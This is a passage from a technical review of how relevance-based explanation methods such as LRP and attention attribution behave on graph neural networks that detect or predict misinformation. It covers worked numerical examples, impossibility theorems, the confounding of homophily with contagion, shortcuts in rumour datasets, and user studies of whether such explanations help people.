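Martirano and colleagues measured influence by counting the users within two steps of the top-ranked ones. Rankings that combined the explainer with confidence often reached the most users on PolitiFact, although VoteRank, which uses only the network structure, did better for small groups. On MuMiN, confidence alone worked best for large groups. This count measures position in the network rather than the spread of misinformation, because an account can reach thousands of others in two steps without ever having shared a false story. It also doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

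### Explaining a prediction of spread

*What Will Make Misinformation Spread* uses GraphSAGE on a graph with several types of nodes and links to predict the spread of misinformation, not whether an account or a post is misleading. Its explanation method, MisInfoExplainer, combines the results of gradient-based and perturbation-based methods into a global explanation of which factors drive the predictions. Bo and colleagues conclude that perturbation worked better, both in their own judgement of the explanations and in quantitative tests.

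This could happen because a global explanation concerns whole kinds of features, and a large change to many nodes can reveal effects that gradients miss. In the earlier example, a person had three contacts who had shared a claim, when two would have been enough, so every gradient is zero. Changing the feature "has shared the claim" for all the contacts at once brings the score down to 0.

The result also raises a concern about LRP's basic rule, which gives those three contacts no relevance either. However, the study did not test LRP, and perturbation methods may have an advantage if the quantitative test, like them, removes or alters inputs. Di Mauro and colleagues found a similar advantage for rankings of links.

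### Do neighbours matter more than text?

Martirano and Comito tried to answer this by comparing the importance of node features with that of links. The answer depended on how they combined the scores:

| How the scores were combined | PolitiFact | MuMiN |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | Features higher | Links higher |
| Average score | Links higher | Links higher |
| Top-scoring items only | Links slightly higher | Features higher |

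Summing the scores favours whichever type of input has more items. If 1,000 features score 0.01 each and 100 links score 0.05 each, the features total 10 and the links total 5, even though the average link is five times as important as the average feature. Both measures are valid, but the sum estimates how much of the prediction came from each source, while the average estimates how much a typical item matters.

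Martirano and Comito conclude that structure matters more in dense networks and features matter more in sparse ones, with MuMiN as the dense example. The sums fit this conclusion, but the top-scoring items show the reverse. The difference in density is also doubtful, because by the paper's own counts, excluding meta-paths, MuMiN has about 1.2 links per node and PolitiFact about 1.5. MuMiN is denser only in the separate graph of users, with about 1.2 links per user compared with 0.5 in PolitiFact. The two datasets also differ in many other ways, so comparing them could not establish a general rule about density.

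In PolitiFact, hashtags and tweets contributed more to the model's predictions than the news articles it was labelling, so the evidence about an article came largely from what people wrote around it. In MuMiN, the claims themselves were among the most important nodes, along with hashtags and images.

This and Chin and colleagues' finding, which credits text over structure, can both be true, because a tweet about an article is both a neighbour and a text. *RumorGuard* (2026), which presents a method for training rumour detectors on graphs of how posts spread, appears to favour structure. It warns that randomly removing pivotal nodes can disrupt the flow of information and make detection less accurate. But removing a pivotal post deletes its words as well as its links, so a drop in accuracy would not show which of them the detector needed.

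Two separate measurements would be more informative. LRP can divide a logit between the features of the node being labelled and those of all other nodes, which shows how much of the evidence came from neighbours. The scrambling test that Karn and Jensen used shows whether it matters who is connected to whom. A model that only averages the tone of all the replies in a thread, for example, could get 80 percent of its relevance from neighbours and still perform just as well on scrambled links, because it uses neighbours only as sources of text.

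## What can a relevance score on a graph not show?

A neighbour can change a prediction without supplying any of the evidence for it. LRP divides up the evidence, so its scores can add up to the full logit and still miss that neighbour's effect.

### A neighbour with nothing to contribute

LRP can give an account zero relevance even when that account changed the score. Suppose account A has shared no flagged posts and its only neighbour, B, has shared 4. A layer that averages these counts over A and its neighbours gives A a value of 2. If A gains another neighbour, E, who has shared none, the average falls to 1.33. LRP divides the 1.33 in proportion to what each account added to the sum, so B gets all of it and E gets 0. E lowered the score by a third, but this appears only as a drop in B's relevance from 2 to 1.33, which a single explanation does not show.

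The sign can also be wrong. If E had shared one flagged post, E's relevance would be +0.33, even though the mean would be 1.67, still below 2.

Both errors arise because E acts through the link weights, which fall from 1/2 to 1/3 when E joins. The rules of Schnake and colleagues treat those weights as fixed and assign no relevance to a feature whose value is zero. The same problem arises with the number of links in a GCN, as in the earlier case of B's thousand extra followers.

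A modeller can adapt the −1 coding that Baldassarre and Azizpour used for "healthy" by subtracting a constant from every feature and adding it back as a bias. The predictions stay the same, but the explanation depends on the constant:

| Number of flagged posts coded as zero | A | B | E | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 2 |
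| 4 | −1.33 | 0 | −1.33 | 4 |

With 2 as the zero point, E's relevance equals its true effect of −0.67, but only because 2 is the mean without E. With 4 as the zero point, B disappears from the explanation instead. Recoding changes only the input features, so in a second layer, a neighbour whose value ReLU has set to zero still pulls the mean toward zero but gets no relevance.

Another option is to give every account a constant feature of 1. Schnake and colleagues did this in their artificial graphs, whose nodes had no other features. It helps with sum aggregation, because each extra neighbour raises the total, but not with mean aggregation, because the mean is 1 however many neighbours an account has.

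The reliable remedy is to remove the neighbour, recompute the link weights and run the model again. For a mean over $n$ accounts, removing account $j$ lowers the result by

$$\frac{x_j - m_j}{n}$$

where $x_j$ is its feature and $m_j$ is the mean of the others. This gives +1.33 for B and −0.67 for E. These are effects of removal and not shares of the score, so they need not add up to 1.33.

### Attention weights

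In a graph attention network, a neighbour can affect the weights of all the others. As *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes, the network computes a raw score $e_{ij}$ from the features of nodes $i$ and $j$, then applies a softmax over all of $i$'s neighbours:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

Suppose A receives a message of 0 from itself and 4 from B, with equal attention, so its value is again 2. E then joins with a message of 0, but its other features, such as age, give it twice as much attention as A or B. The weights become 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for E, and A's value falls to 1. If LRP holds the attention weights constant, it assigns a relevance of 1 to B and 0 to E, even though adding E halved A's value.

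Schnake and colleagues do not include graph attention networks in their list of models that GNN-LRP covers, but researchers have developed LRP rules for attention in language models. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared two of them. CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the messages and half to the attention weights, then passes the second half through the softmax:

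$$R(e_j) = e_j\left(R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_k R(\alpha_k)\right)$$

In the example, B's message and B's attention weight each get a relevance of 0.5. If the raw scores are 0 for A and B and 0.69 for E, the softmax rule in AttnLRP gives E a relevance of $0.69 \times (0 - 0.5 \times 0.5) = -0.17$. The negative sign correctly indicates that E lowered the score. But adding 1 to every raw score, which leaves all the attention weights unchanged, moves E's relevance to −0.42 and B's from 0 to 0.38. The sign of E's relevance is therefore informative here, but its size depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

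*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that the softmax rule is another case of gradient times input, so automatic differentiation can compute it.

You et al. tested CP-LRP and AttnLRP on BERT, a language model, by removing one word at a time and comparing the change in the logit with the word's relevance. On film-review sentences, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. CP-LRP's results are surprising because the test masked words in the attention layers, which raises the weights of the remaining words, and CP-LRP ignores that effect by holding attention constant. Holding attention constant helped most in the middle and later layers of BERT's 12, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in the early ones, so the result may not carry over to a graph network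 with two layers.

AttnLRP also makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. give the example $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, equal splitting gives them 6 each and the last number 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the numbers get 12, 6 and 6. The walk D→B→A in the four-account example also multiplies three numbers, the two link weights of 1 and D's 2 flagged posts. If links received relevance too, D's posts would get either 0.5 or 1 of the 2 units, depending on how the software grouped the multiplication. The usual practice of holding links constant avoids this, which is a good argument for it despite what it misses.

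*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines LRP rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers, so a new architecture needs no new rules if it uses only known operations. A program could then follow relevance into the calculation of attention or degree weights, but someone would still have to choose a rule for dividing relevance between the factors of a product.

### Attribution from the attention weights themselves

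*Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents GATT, a different way to score links in node classification. GATT finds every place where a link occurs on a route to the target. For each one, it multiplies the link's attention weight by the weights on the rest of the route, then adds up the results. In one of the paper's examples, a link reaches the target directly with a weight of 0.25. It also carries information with a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, which the target then keeps with a weight of 0.25. The link's score is $0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$.

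To test this, Shin and colleagues weakened one link at a time in networks of papers and web pages. On the Cora citation network, GATT's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the fall in the predicted class's probability, compared with 0.18 for the usual practice of averaging attention over layers. The method did much worse on GATv2, a later version of the graph attention network, where the correlations were 0.10 and 0.01. One possible reason is that they weakened a link by setting its raw score to zero, which gave the link more attention if that score was negative.

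Another test used a simulated infection, in which the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a link on the path above a link off it. For the original attention network, GATT scored 0.998 and integrated gradients 0.947. For GATv2, GATT scored 0.863 and the best alternative 0.818. The comparison did not include LRP.

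GATT shows where the model's attention went but ignores the content of the messages. In the example with E, GATT scores E's link 0.5 and B's 0.25, while LRP with constant attention scores them 0 and 1. Both are correct, since E received half the attention and B supplied all the content. LRP already multiplies the weights along a route by the content at its start, so listing GATT's scores beside LRP's would show which neighbours, like E, receive attention but supply no content.

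### Links that are not there

A model may classify an account as a spreader partly because the account follows no fact-checkers. LRP cannot identify the fact-checkers that the account doesn't follow, because a missing link has a weight of zero and passes on no signal that could receive a share of the relevance.

In the four-account example, suppose a fact-checker, F, has shared 3 corrections and A does not follow F. A's logit is 5 and F's relevance is 0. If A did follow F, A's first-layer value would be $1 - 3 = -2$, which ReLU turns into 0, and the logit would fall to 4. The gradient with respect to the missing link is not zero, so it can at least flag the link as one that might matter, but it predicts a fall of 3 instead of 1 because it doesn't account for the ReLU switching off.

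A model can also learn to use isolation from fact-checkers as a signal. If its score is 3 minus the number of fact-checkers an account follows, an account that follows none scores 3, and LRP assigns all of that score to the bias. Conservation does not change this, because it constrains only the total relevance and cannot add an input that the graph lacks. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) also requires conservation in its version of LRP for changing graphs, so the same limit applies there.

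If the modeller suspects that a specific missing link matters, such as a link to a fact-checker, they can add a feature coded +1 for accounts that follow no fact-checker and −1 for the rest, and retrain. LRP can then score that absence as it scores any other feature. The modeller can also add the link itself and run the model again without retraining. In a network of 24,340 accounts like the one Siddique and colleagues studied, testing every possible new incoming link to one account takes about 24,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model. Testing every pair of these links takes about 296 million. It also matters whether the link is missing from the platform or only from the data.

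### One class or the difference between two

LRP usually starts from a single logit, as Higgins and colleagues did when comparing its rules, but a prediction depends on how far one logit exceeds the others. Suppose the model in the four-account example also has a class for accounts that spread refutations, with a logit of 4:

| Account | Relevance for "spreads the false story" | Relevance for "spreads the refutation" | Difference |
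|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 1 |

B supports the refutation class more than it supports the predicted label, so it narrows the gap between the two. The relevance scores for the first logit alone don't show this, because B ties for the highest score there. If these are the only classes, the model gives A a 73 percent chance of spreading the false story. Setting B's features to zero would raise that to 88 percent, provided no neuron switched on or off.

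To explain the gap between two classes' logits, one can start LRP from their difference. This requires a new output whose weights are one class's final weights minus the other's. If the last layer uses the basic rule, the result is the same as subtracting one class's explanation from the other's, whatever rules the earlier layers use, because those layers pass relevance back in fixed proportions. With the gamma rule in the last layer, the two results can differ.

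With three or more classes, the analyst has to choose what to compare the predicted class with. The runner-up is the natural choice for explaining why the model did not pick another label. Subtracting the average over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues suggest, gives a broader comparison but may highlight evidence that only rules out a class nobody was considering.

*Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (Chin and Lee, 2025) introduced CT-LRP, a word filter for models that classify whole reply trees. If a word has positive relevance for both the predicted class and another class, the program deletes the word and runs the model again, rather than subtracting one explanation from another. It keeps the word in the explanation only if the predicted class's logit falls further than the other class's.

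Applied to accounts, this filter would drop B, whose removal lowers the predicted class's score by 2 units and the other class's by 3. But it would also drop any account with negative relevance for the predicted class. An account with relevance −1 for "spreads the false story" and −4 for "spreads the refutation" widens the gap between the two scores by 3. The filter would not show this account, but subtracting the second relevance from the first would.

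### Totals that cancel

An account can have a relevance of zero because it had no influence or because its influences cancelled out. Suppose a model uses separate weights for following and for arguing in replies. A follows B, who passes on F's flagged posts, and this route adds 3 to A's score. A also argues with G, who passes on the same posts, and this route subtracts 3, so F's total relevance is zero. Removing F's features would indeed leave A's score unchanged, but suspending G would remove the negative route and raise A's score by at least 3.

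Reporting positive and negative relevance separately helps reveal cancellation, and GNN-LRP makes this possible for walks. But the two amounts depend on how finely the score is divided. In the original example, C's two walks contribute 1 each, so nothing cancels at that level, but C's features contribute +4 and −2. Dividing the score further among hidden neurons can make these two amounts larger but never smaller. If two neurons do nearly the same thing but have opposite final weights, both amounts can be huge without meaning much. An explanation should therefore include the net score, its positive and negative parts, and the level at which they were separated.

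### The Taylor argument for LRP

Another objection is that the theory behind LRP's rules does not justify the shares of relevance they assign.

That theory, deep Taylor decomposition, picks a root point for each neuron, a nearby input at which the neuron's output is zero, and credits each feature with the change in output on the way from the root point to the actual input. The neuron with 3 flagged posts and 2 corrections has an output of $3 - 2 = 1$. Its output is zero wherever the two counts are equal, so any such point can serve as the root:

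| Rule | Root point (posts, corrections) | Flagged posts | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| z⁺ | (2, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| w² | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None in use | (5, 5) | −2 | 3 |

The relevance scores in every row add up to 1. In the last row, the corrections have positive relevance for a label they worked against, and the Taylor formula does not rule out this assignment.

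Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, prove a more general version of this for networks with several layers. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the theory reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point. When the root point is zero, this is gradient times input. If the root points move with the input, how they move affects the result, and they can be chosen to justify any explanation.

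They also found that LRP's rules break one of the theory's conditions. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and the approximation is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. Points in the same region must have the same gradient, but in a random three-layer network with ten inputs, only 38.7 percent of the gamma rule's root points had the same gradient as the input. About 14 percent produced the same output as the input, so they could not explain the output. The network was untrained, but it is still a counterexample to any general guarantee that the rules meet the condition.

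Defenders of LRP have replied mainly with evidence that the method works. Arras and colleagues tested the z⁺ rule on a model that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and found that it highlighted the relevant object very well. They suggested that the failures Sixt and colleagues reported might mostly affect extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a model that was 93 percent accurate and compared 1,000 explanations. Changing the question changed the highlighted area, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question produced almost the same highlighting as explaining the right one. The question enters this model early, alongside the image features, so the relevant object stands out whatever answer the later layers produce. An explanation of a misinformation classifier could likewise correctly highlight a suspicious group of accounts and look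 the same for every label.

Another reply is to mix rules, using the basic rule in the upper layers and z⁺ below. Sixt and Landgraf accept that this makes explanations differ between classes again, but they add that the explanations still hardly depend on the later layers that use z⁺.

Schnake and colleagues justify GNN-LRP with the same theory, assuming that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that stays roughly constant nearby. They also cite their deletion tests. For the basic rule, they have a stronger argument, to which Sixt and Landgraf's objection does not apply. In a network without biases, shrinking every link weight by the same factor shrinks the input to each neuron without changing its sign, so no ReLU switches on or off. The expansion into walks therefore stays within one linear region as the weights shrink towards zero. This argument does not cover the gamma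 rule with $\gamma > 0$, which did better in most of their tests. Since the case for that rule rests on those tests, a user should present it as empirical.

### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a relevance score can tell someone how a model would behave if a feature changed. They prove that for a large class of methods it may be no better than guessing. The methods have to satisfy two conditions:

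- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as an input of all zeros.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, satisfy both. The theorem also requires a baseline that includes values outside the range of changes in question, and models that can represent enough different functions, as ordinary ReLU networks can.

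Under these conditions, take any two behaviours, such as "one more flagged post raises the score" and "one more lowers it". For any test that uses only the feature's relevance,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the worst-case chance that a test recognises a model with one behaviour, and specificity is the same chance for a model with the other behaviour. A test with 90 percent sensitivity has at most 10 percent specificity. Someone could match that by ignoring the explanation and guessing at random, choosing the first behaviour 90 percent of the time.

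The relevance assigned to an account's flagged posts does not show how the model's output would change if the account had another one. Suppose one model's output equals the number of flagged posts, while another's rises by 2 per flagged post up to two posts and then falls by 1 for each further post. Both models output 0 for no posts and 3 for three posts, so any complete method with a baseline of zero must assign the three posts a total relevance of 3 in both cases. A fourth post would raise the first model's output to 4 and lower the second's to 2.

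Basic LRP gives the posts a relevance of 3 in the first model. In the second, where the slope is −1, it gives them −3 and assigns the remaining 6 to the bias. The posts' scores can differ between the models because basic LRP does not satisfy completeness. Bach and colleagues suggest restoring the total by spreading the bias relevance over the inputs, but that would give the posts 3 in both models.

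The theorem seems not to apply directly to the basic rule. If the networks have no biases, the rule is complete for a baseline of zero, but the networks are too limited for the theorem because doubling all their inputs doubles their output. The output of a network with flagged posts as its only input could not rise and then fall as the second model's does. Adding biases makes the networks flexible enough, but then the rule is not complete. The theorem also assumes that an explanation depends only on the function a model computes, but the other LRP rules can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

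When a feature is not zero, dividing its basic LRP relevance by its value gives the gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is reliable for small enough changes. The gradient gives little information about larger changes, such as removing an account. In Higgins and colleagues' planted-signal tests, LRP and integrated gradients gave almost identical results, so a warning about one probably applies to the other.

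Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues give reason to take the warning seriously. The researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used the explanations to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the model was sensitive to that feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The study did not test LRP or use graph data.

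Baldassarre and Azizpour describe LRP as identifying what contributed most to a prediction, as opposed to how the prediction would vary. This description is fair, but a moderator who reads that C contributed 2 of 5 units will naturally infer what would happen without C. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Testing what happens without C takes one run, but their general method can take many. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1 percent response to a 5 percent change more than 90 percent of the time.

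Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that their scores answer the user's question. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar scores, so two of them may agree because they share assumptions.

Another theorem does cover LRP, because it applies to any way of ranking features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here appears to mean that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose B and C always share the same posts. Two training runs may then produce equally accurate classifiers, one relying on B and the other on C. A faithful ranking would change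 with the classifier, so a ranking that stayed the same would misdescribe one of them. Training the classifier several times and averaging the relevances would show B and C as roughly tied. That describes the evidence in the data better than either ranking, but if a platform used only one of those models to label A, the average doesn't explain that label.

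## Does high relevance mean that one account influenced another?

Suppose a model labels account A a spreader, and LRP gives a neighbour, B, the highest relevance. A moderator could take this to mean any of three things:

- The model used B's data to label A.
- A's label would change if B's data changed.
- B caused A to share something false.

In the four-account example, B's relevance was 2 of the 5 units in A's score. If the explanation is faithful, B's data contributed to the score. The explanation also helps predict how the score would change if B's data changed, although a removal test should confirm the prediction. But both claims concern calculations on stored data. Whether B influenced A depends on what A would have shared if B had posted nothing.

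### Similar people connect

Parents sometimes ask, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, list reasons why someone might say yes. The friend's example may inspire them to jump, which is contagion. The two may have become friends because both love thrills, which is homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect. Or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them. Restraining the friend would stop the other person from jumping only if the cause was contagion.

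Homophily alone can make neighbours good predictors. Suppose half of all accounts distrust vaccines, and 20 percent of these accounts share a certain false story, as do 2 percent of the others. No account influences another, but 90 percent of links join accounts with the same view. If account B shared the story, it probably distrusts vaccines, so a linked account A probably does too, and A's chance of sharing the story is 17 percent. If B did not share it, A's chance is 10 percent. A GNN should therefore use B's post as a clue to A's views, and LRP should give B relevance, even though the post had no effect on A.

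If the data don't record those views, the network data generally can't separate homophily from contagion. Shalizi and Thomas show this with a diagram of causes:

$$\text{B shares} \leftarrow \text{B's views} \rightarrow \text{link} \leftarrow \text{A's views} \rightarrow \text{A shares}$$

The views of two accounts, A and B, affect whether they connect, so among connected accounts, one account's views predict the other's. B's sharing can then predict A's later sharing without causing it. Controlling for both accounts' past behaviour doesn't remove this association, and neither does assuming that all effects are linear. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because networks with and without influence between accounts can produce the same observations.

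The direction of a link doesn't establish influence either. Some researchers have argued that if A follows B but B doesn't follow A, influence should make B's behaviour predict A's better than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had a hidden trait but didn't influence each other. The difference still pointed towards influence in about 77 percent of the runs, whereas an unbiased test would do so in about half. A walk such as D→B→A is no better evidence, because its direction comes from how the model passes information.

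Relevance for an account's own features can mislead in the same way. In another of their simulations, people copied randomly chosen neighbours, and a fixed trait affected who was connected to whom but not what anyone chose. After 3,000 steps, the trait still predicted people's choices. A misinformation model might similarly assign relevance to an account's age when the story had simply spread among accounts of similar age.

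One option is to measure the hidden traits, or at least those that affect either the links or the behaviour. *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) represents them by latent positions, which describe who tends to connect with whom. This helps only if the positions capture the traits that matter. Shalizi and Thomas proposed putting limits on the possible effect instead of estimating it exactly, and *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (2026) takes up this approach.

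### Exposure that the graph does not record

Connected people also tend to encounter the same things. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, gives the example of two students who gain weight after fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and gym in their neighbourhood. Both responded to the same change, but it can look as if one influenced the other. Two accounts might likewise share a false story because their owners watched the same television programme.

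Platforms also show people posts from accounts they don't follow. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the recommendation code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2023. For each request, the code gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user did not follow. A may therefore have seen a false story through an account with no link to A in a follower graph. If B also shared the story, B can receive relevance while the account A saw it from receives none.

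Twitter's repost data identify the account that reposted and the original poster, but nobody in between, as *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020) explains. If D posts a story, B reposts it and A reposts it after seeing B's repost, the data link both A and B directly to D. No explanation based on that graph can show that the story reached A through B. Researchers often fill in the missing steps by assuming, for example, that A saw the story from whichever contact reposted it most recently. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) shows that different assumptions produce different chains from the same reposts.

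Sampling removes still more. *Variation across Scales* (2020) compared a complete set of tweets containing about three million repost cascades with a sample of the same tweets. Only 39 percent of the cascades appeared in the sample at all, and 17 percent appeared in full, most of them very small.

### What would support a causal claim

The best evidence of influence comes from experiments that change what people see. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues, 2012) reports one on 253 million Facebook users in 2010. When a user's friend shared a link, the researchers randomly decided whether that user's feed could show it. Users shared 0.191 percent of the links their feeds could show and 0.025 percent of the links the researchers hid, so exposure made sharing about seven times as likely.

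Some people shared a hidden link anyway, often soon after their friend did. The median delay was 20 hours, compared with 6 hours when the feed could show the link. People were also more likely to share a hidden link if more of their friends had shared it. Without the experiment, both patterns would have looked like influence.

In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) used the Facebook experiment to check how wrong an ordinary observational study would be. They replaced the randomly chosen comparison group with users who simply had not seen the link, then tried to correct for the differences between the groups.

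| Comparison | Exposure makes sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 6.8 times as likely | none |
| Observational, no correction | 28.5 times | 320% |
| Corrected for age and gender | about 22 times | 231% |
| Also corrected for past sharing from the same website | 8.9 times | 31% |
| Corrected for all 3,719 variables | 7.4 times | under 10% |

Past sharing worked well because it reflects interests that the other variables don't capture. It would help less with new stories or accounts, which have little history. The experiment covered all kinds of links, so the effect for false stories may be larger or smaller.

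The effect of exposure was still large. On these figures, about 85 percent of the shares by exposed users would not have happened without the exposure, assuming that seeing a link never discouraged anyone from sharing it. But the experiment measures an average effect, and neither that average nor a high relevance for B can identify which individual shares the exposure caused.

Platforms sometimes create natural experiments when they change something for their own reasons. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter suddenly removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) followed more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterwards, including among followers of the removed accounts. Other events during the same days made it impossible to measure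 the size of the effect.

A similar removal could test whether relevance is related to influence. Before the removal, researchers could use relevance to identify the followers whose labels depended most on the accounts being removed. Afterwards, they could check whether those followers changed their sharing the most. They would need to compare followers with similar past behaviour, since homophily could otherwise produce the same pattern. Without a test like this, MisInfoExplainer's findings on what drives spread are only hypotheses about real networks.

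### Shortcuts in rumour datasets

A model can also use neighbours and words that have nothing to do with how rumours work, because of how researchers collected the data. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, examined Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME, the datasets Chin and colleagues used when they applied LRP to reply trees. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labelled "true" and 78 contain his name, so with a random split, a model can score well by recognising the name.

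Wu and Hooi therefore kept training and test events separate, as Nielsen and McConville did for MuMiN. With this split, the accuracy of existing models on Twitter16 fell from 73–90 percent to 29–44 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Bi-GCN, the graph classifier that labels whole reply trees, was the most accurate of these models on unseen events, at 44.3 percent.

Patterns of spread can be a shortcut too. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine posts from several earlier collections, some of which contain only one label. Wu and Hooi trained a simple classifier using only the number of interactions with each post and the time they spanned. On unseen events in Twitter16, it was right 55.6 percent of the time, beating all eight existing models they tested. On PHEME, which has a single source, it did about as well as guessing. A graph model could therefore seem to have learned how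 rumours spread when it had only learned which collection a post came from.

Other tests support this. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, tried to predict labels from the 40 most common words in a dataset, and separately from the date. Both methods worked far too well on Twitter15, Twitter16 and the ISOT news data. The best GNN in Kuntur and colleagues' comparison scored 96.8 percent on ISOT. PHEME passed the word test, but models trained on it can learn other shortcuts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, trained a text classifier on PHEME posts in which sentiment correlated with the label, then reversed the correlation in the test set. Accuracy was 31 percent, compared with 90 percent after training on a random sample of the same size.

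Relevance maps could help find such shortcuts. An analyst could add up the relevance of each word or account across all threads with the same predicted label. If "Paul" and "Walker" came near the top for "true rumour", the analyst could then test for a shortcut by removing the name or holding out the whole event.

High relevance for a publisher could mean that the publisher is reliable, or that the dataset's creators took only one kind of post from that account, and the relevance map would look the same either way. Most publishers in Twitter15 have posts with only one label. When Wu and Hooi gave their model a summary of each publisher's other posts, its accuracy on unseen events was about 20 points higher than the best existing model's on Twitter15 and Twitter16, but only 3 points higher on PHEME.

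LRP could also miss a shortcut based on the number of replies, because it treats a GCN's link weights as fixed. The small classifier that Wu and Hooi used is a better check for that shortcut.

### Do explanations help people?

For *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) showed 180 people 12 political headlines, each with an automated fact-checker's verdict. Most participants also saw one of five kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words or readers' comments. The explanations had limited effects on whether people agreed with the verdict or intended to share the story, but they made people's judgements more alike, which suggests that people relied on them.

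Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, found much larger effects. They asked the language model GPT-4o to write two kinds of explanation for claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact: content explanations, which discussed the wording, and social explanations, which discussed the speaker, including their job, party and record of true and false statements. In the first study, 213 people each judged eight COVID-19 claims. In the second, 231 people judged claims about COVID-19 or politics and saw the two explanations one after the other. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

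| Explanations shown | Study 1, COVID-19 | Study 2, COVID-19 | Study 2, politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 47.7 | 56.5 |
| Content only | 73.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Social only | 70.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Both, in agreement (content first / social first) | 85.1 (together) | 73.7 / 68.8 | 70.2 / 77.8 |
| Both, in conflict (content first / social first) | 60.6 (together) | 31.6 / 35.4 | 29.3 / 22.2 |

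Content and social explanations helped about equally, and two explanations that agreed helped most. Conflicting explanations did not help in the first study, though participants rated them more useful than either kind alone. In the second study, people who saw conflicting explanations did worse than chance, which suggests that they often followed the wrong one.

This result may differ from Lim and Perrault's because their participants saw the verdict with or without an explanation, while Gong and colleagues hid it, so the explanation was the only hint about the answer. The benefit may also depend on which claims the researchers selected. In the larger pool they chose from, GPT-4o's verdict was right for 87 percent of claims with conflicting explanations but only 44 percent of claims whose explanations agreed.

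Neither experiment tested explanations based on neighbours in a network. The social explanations from Gong and colleagues describe the person who made the claim, because their data had no network information. GPT-4o wrote these explanations from a list of facts, so they also don't show how a trained classifier reached its label. It is still unknown whether a moderator would judge A more accurately after learning that B contributed 2 of 5 units. A good experiment would include accounts that the model mislabelled and ask participants whether they thought B had influenced A.

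### Judging an account by its contacts

An explanation can be faithful and still be a poor reason to act against someone. In the vaccine example, having a contact who shared the false story raised A's chance of sharing it from 10 to 17 percent. That is useful to a classifier, but 83 percent of accounts in A's position never shared the story. *Easy-access online social media metrics are associated with misinformation sharing activity* (2024) reports a similar problem with simple measures such as follower counts and account age. These measures show group tendencies, but their values for users who share reliable news and users who share unreliable news overlap too much to support firm conclusions about individuals.

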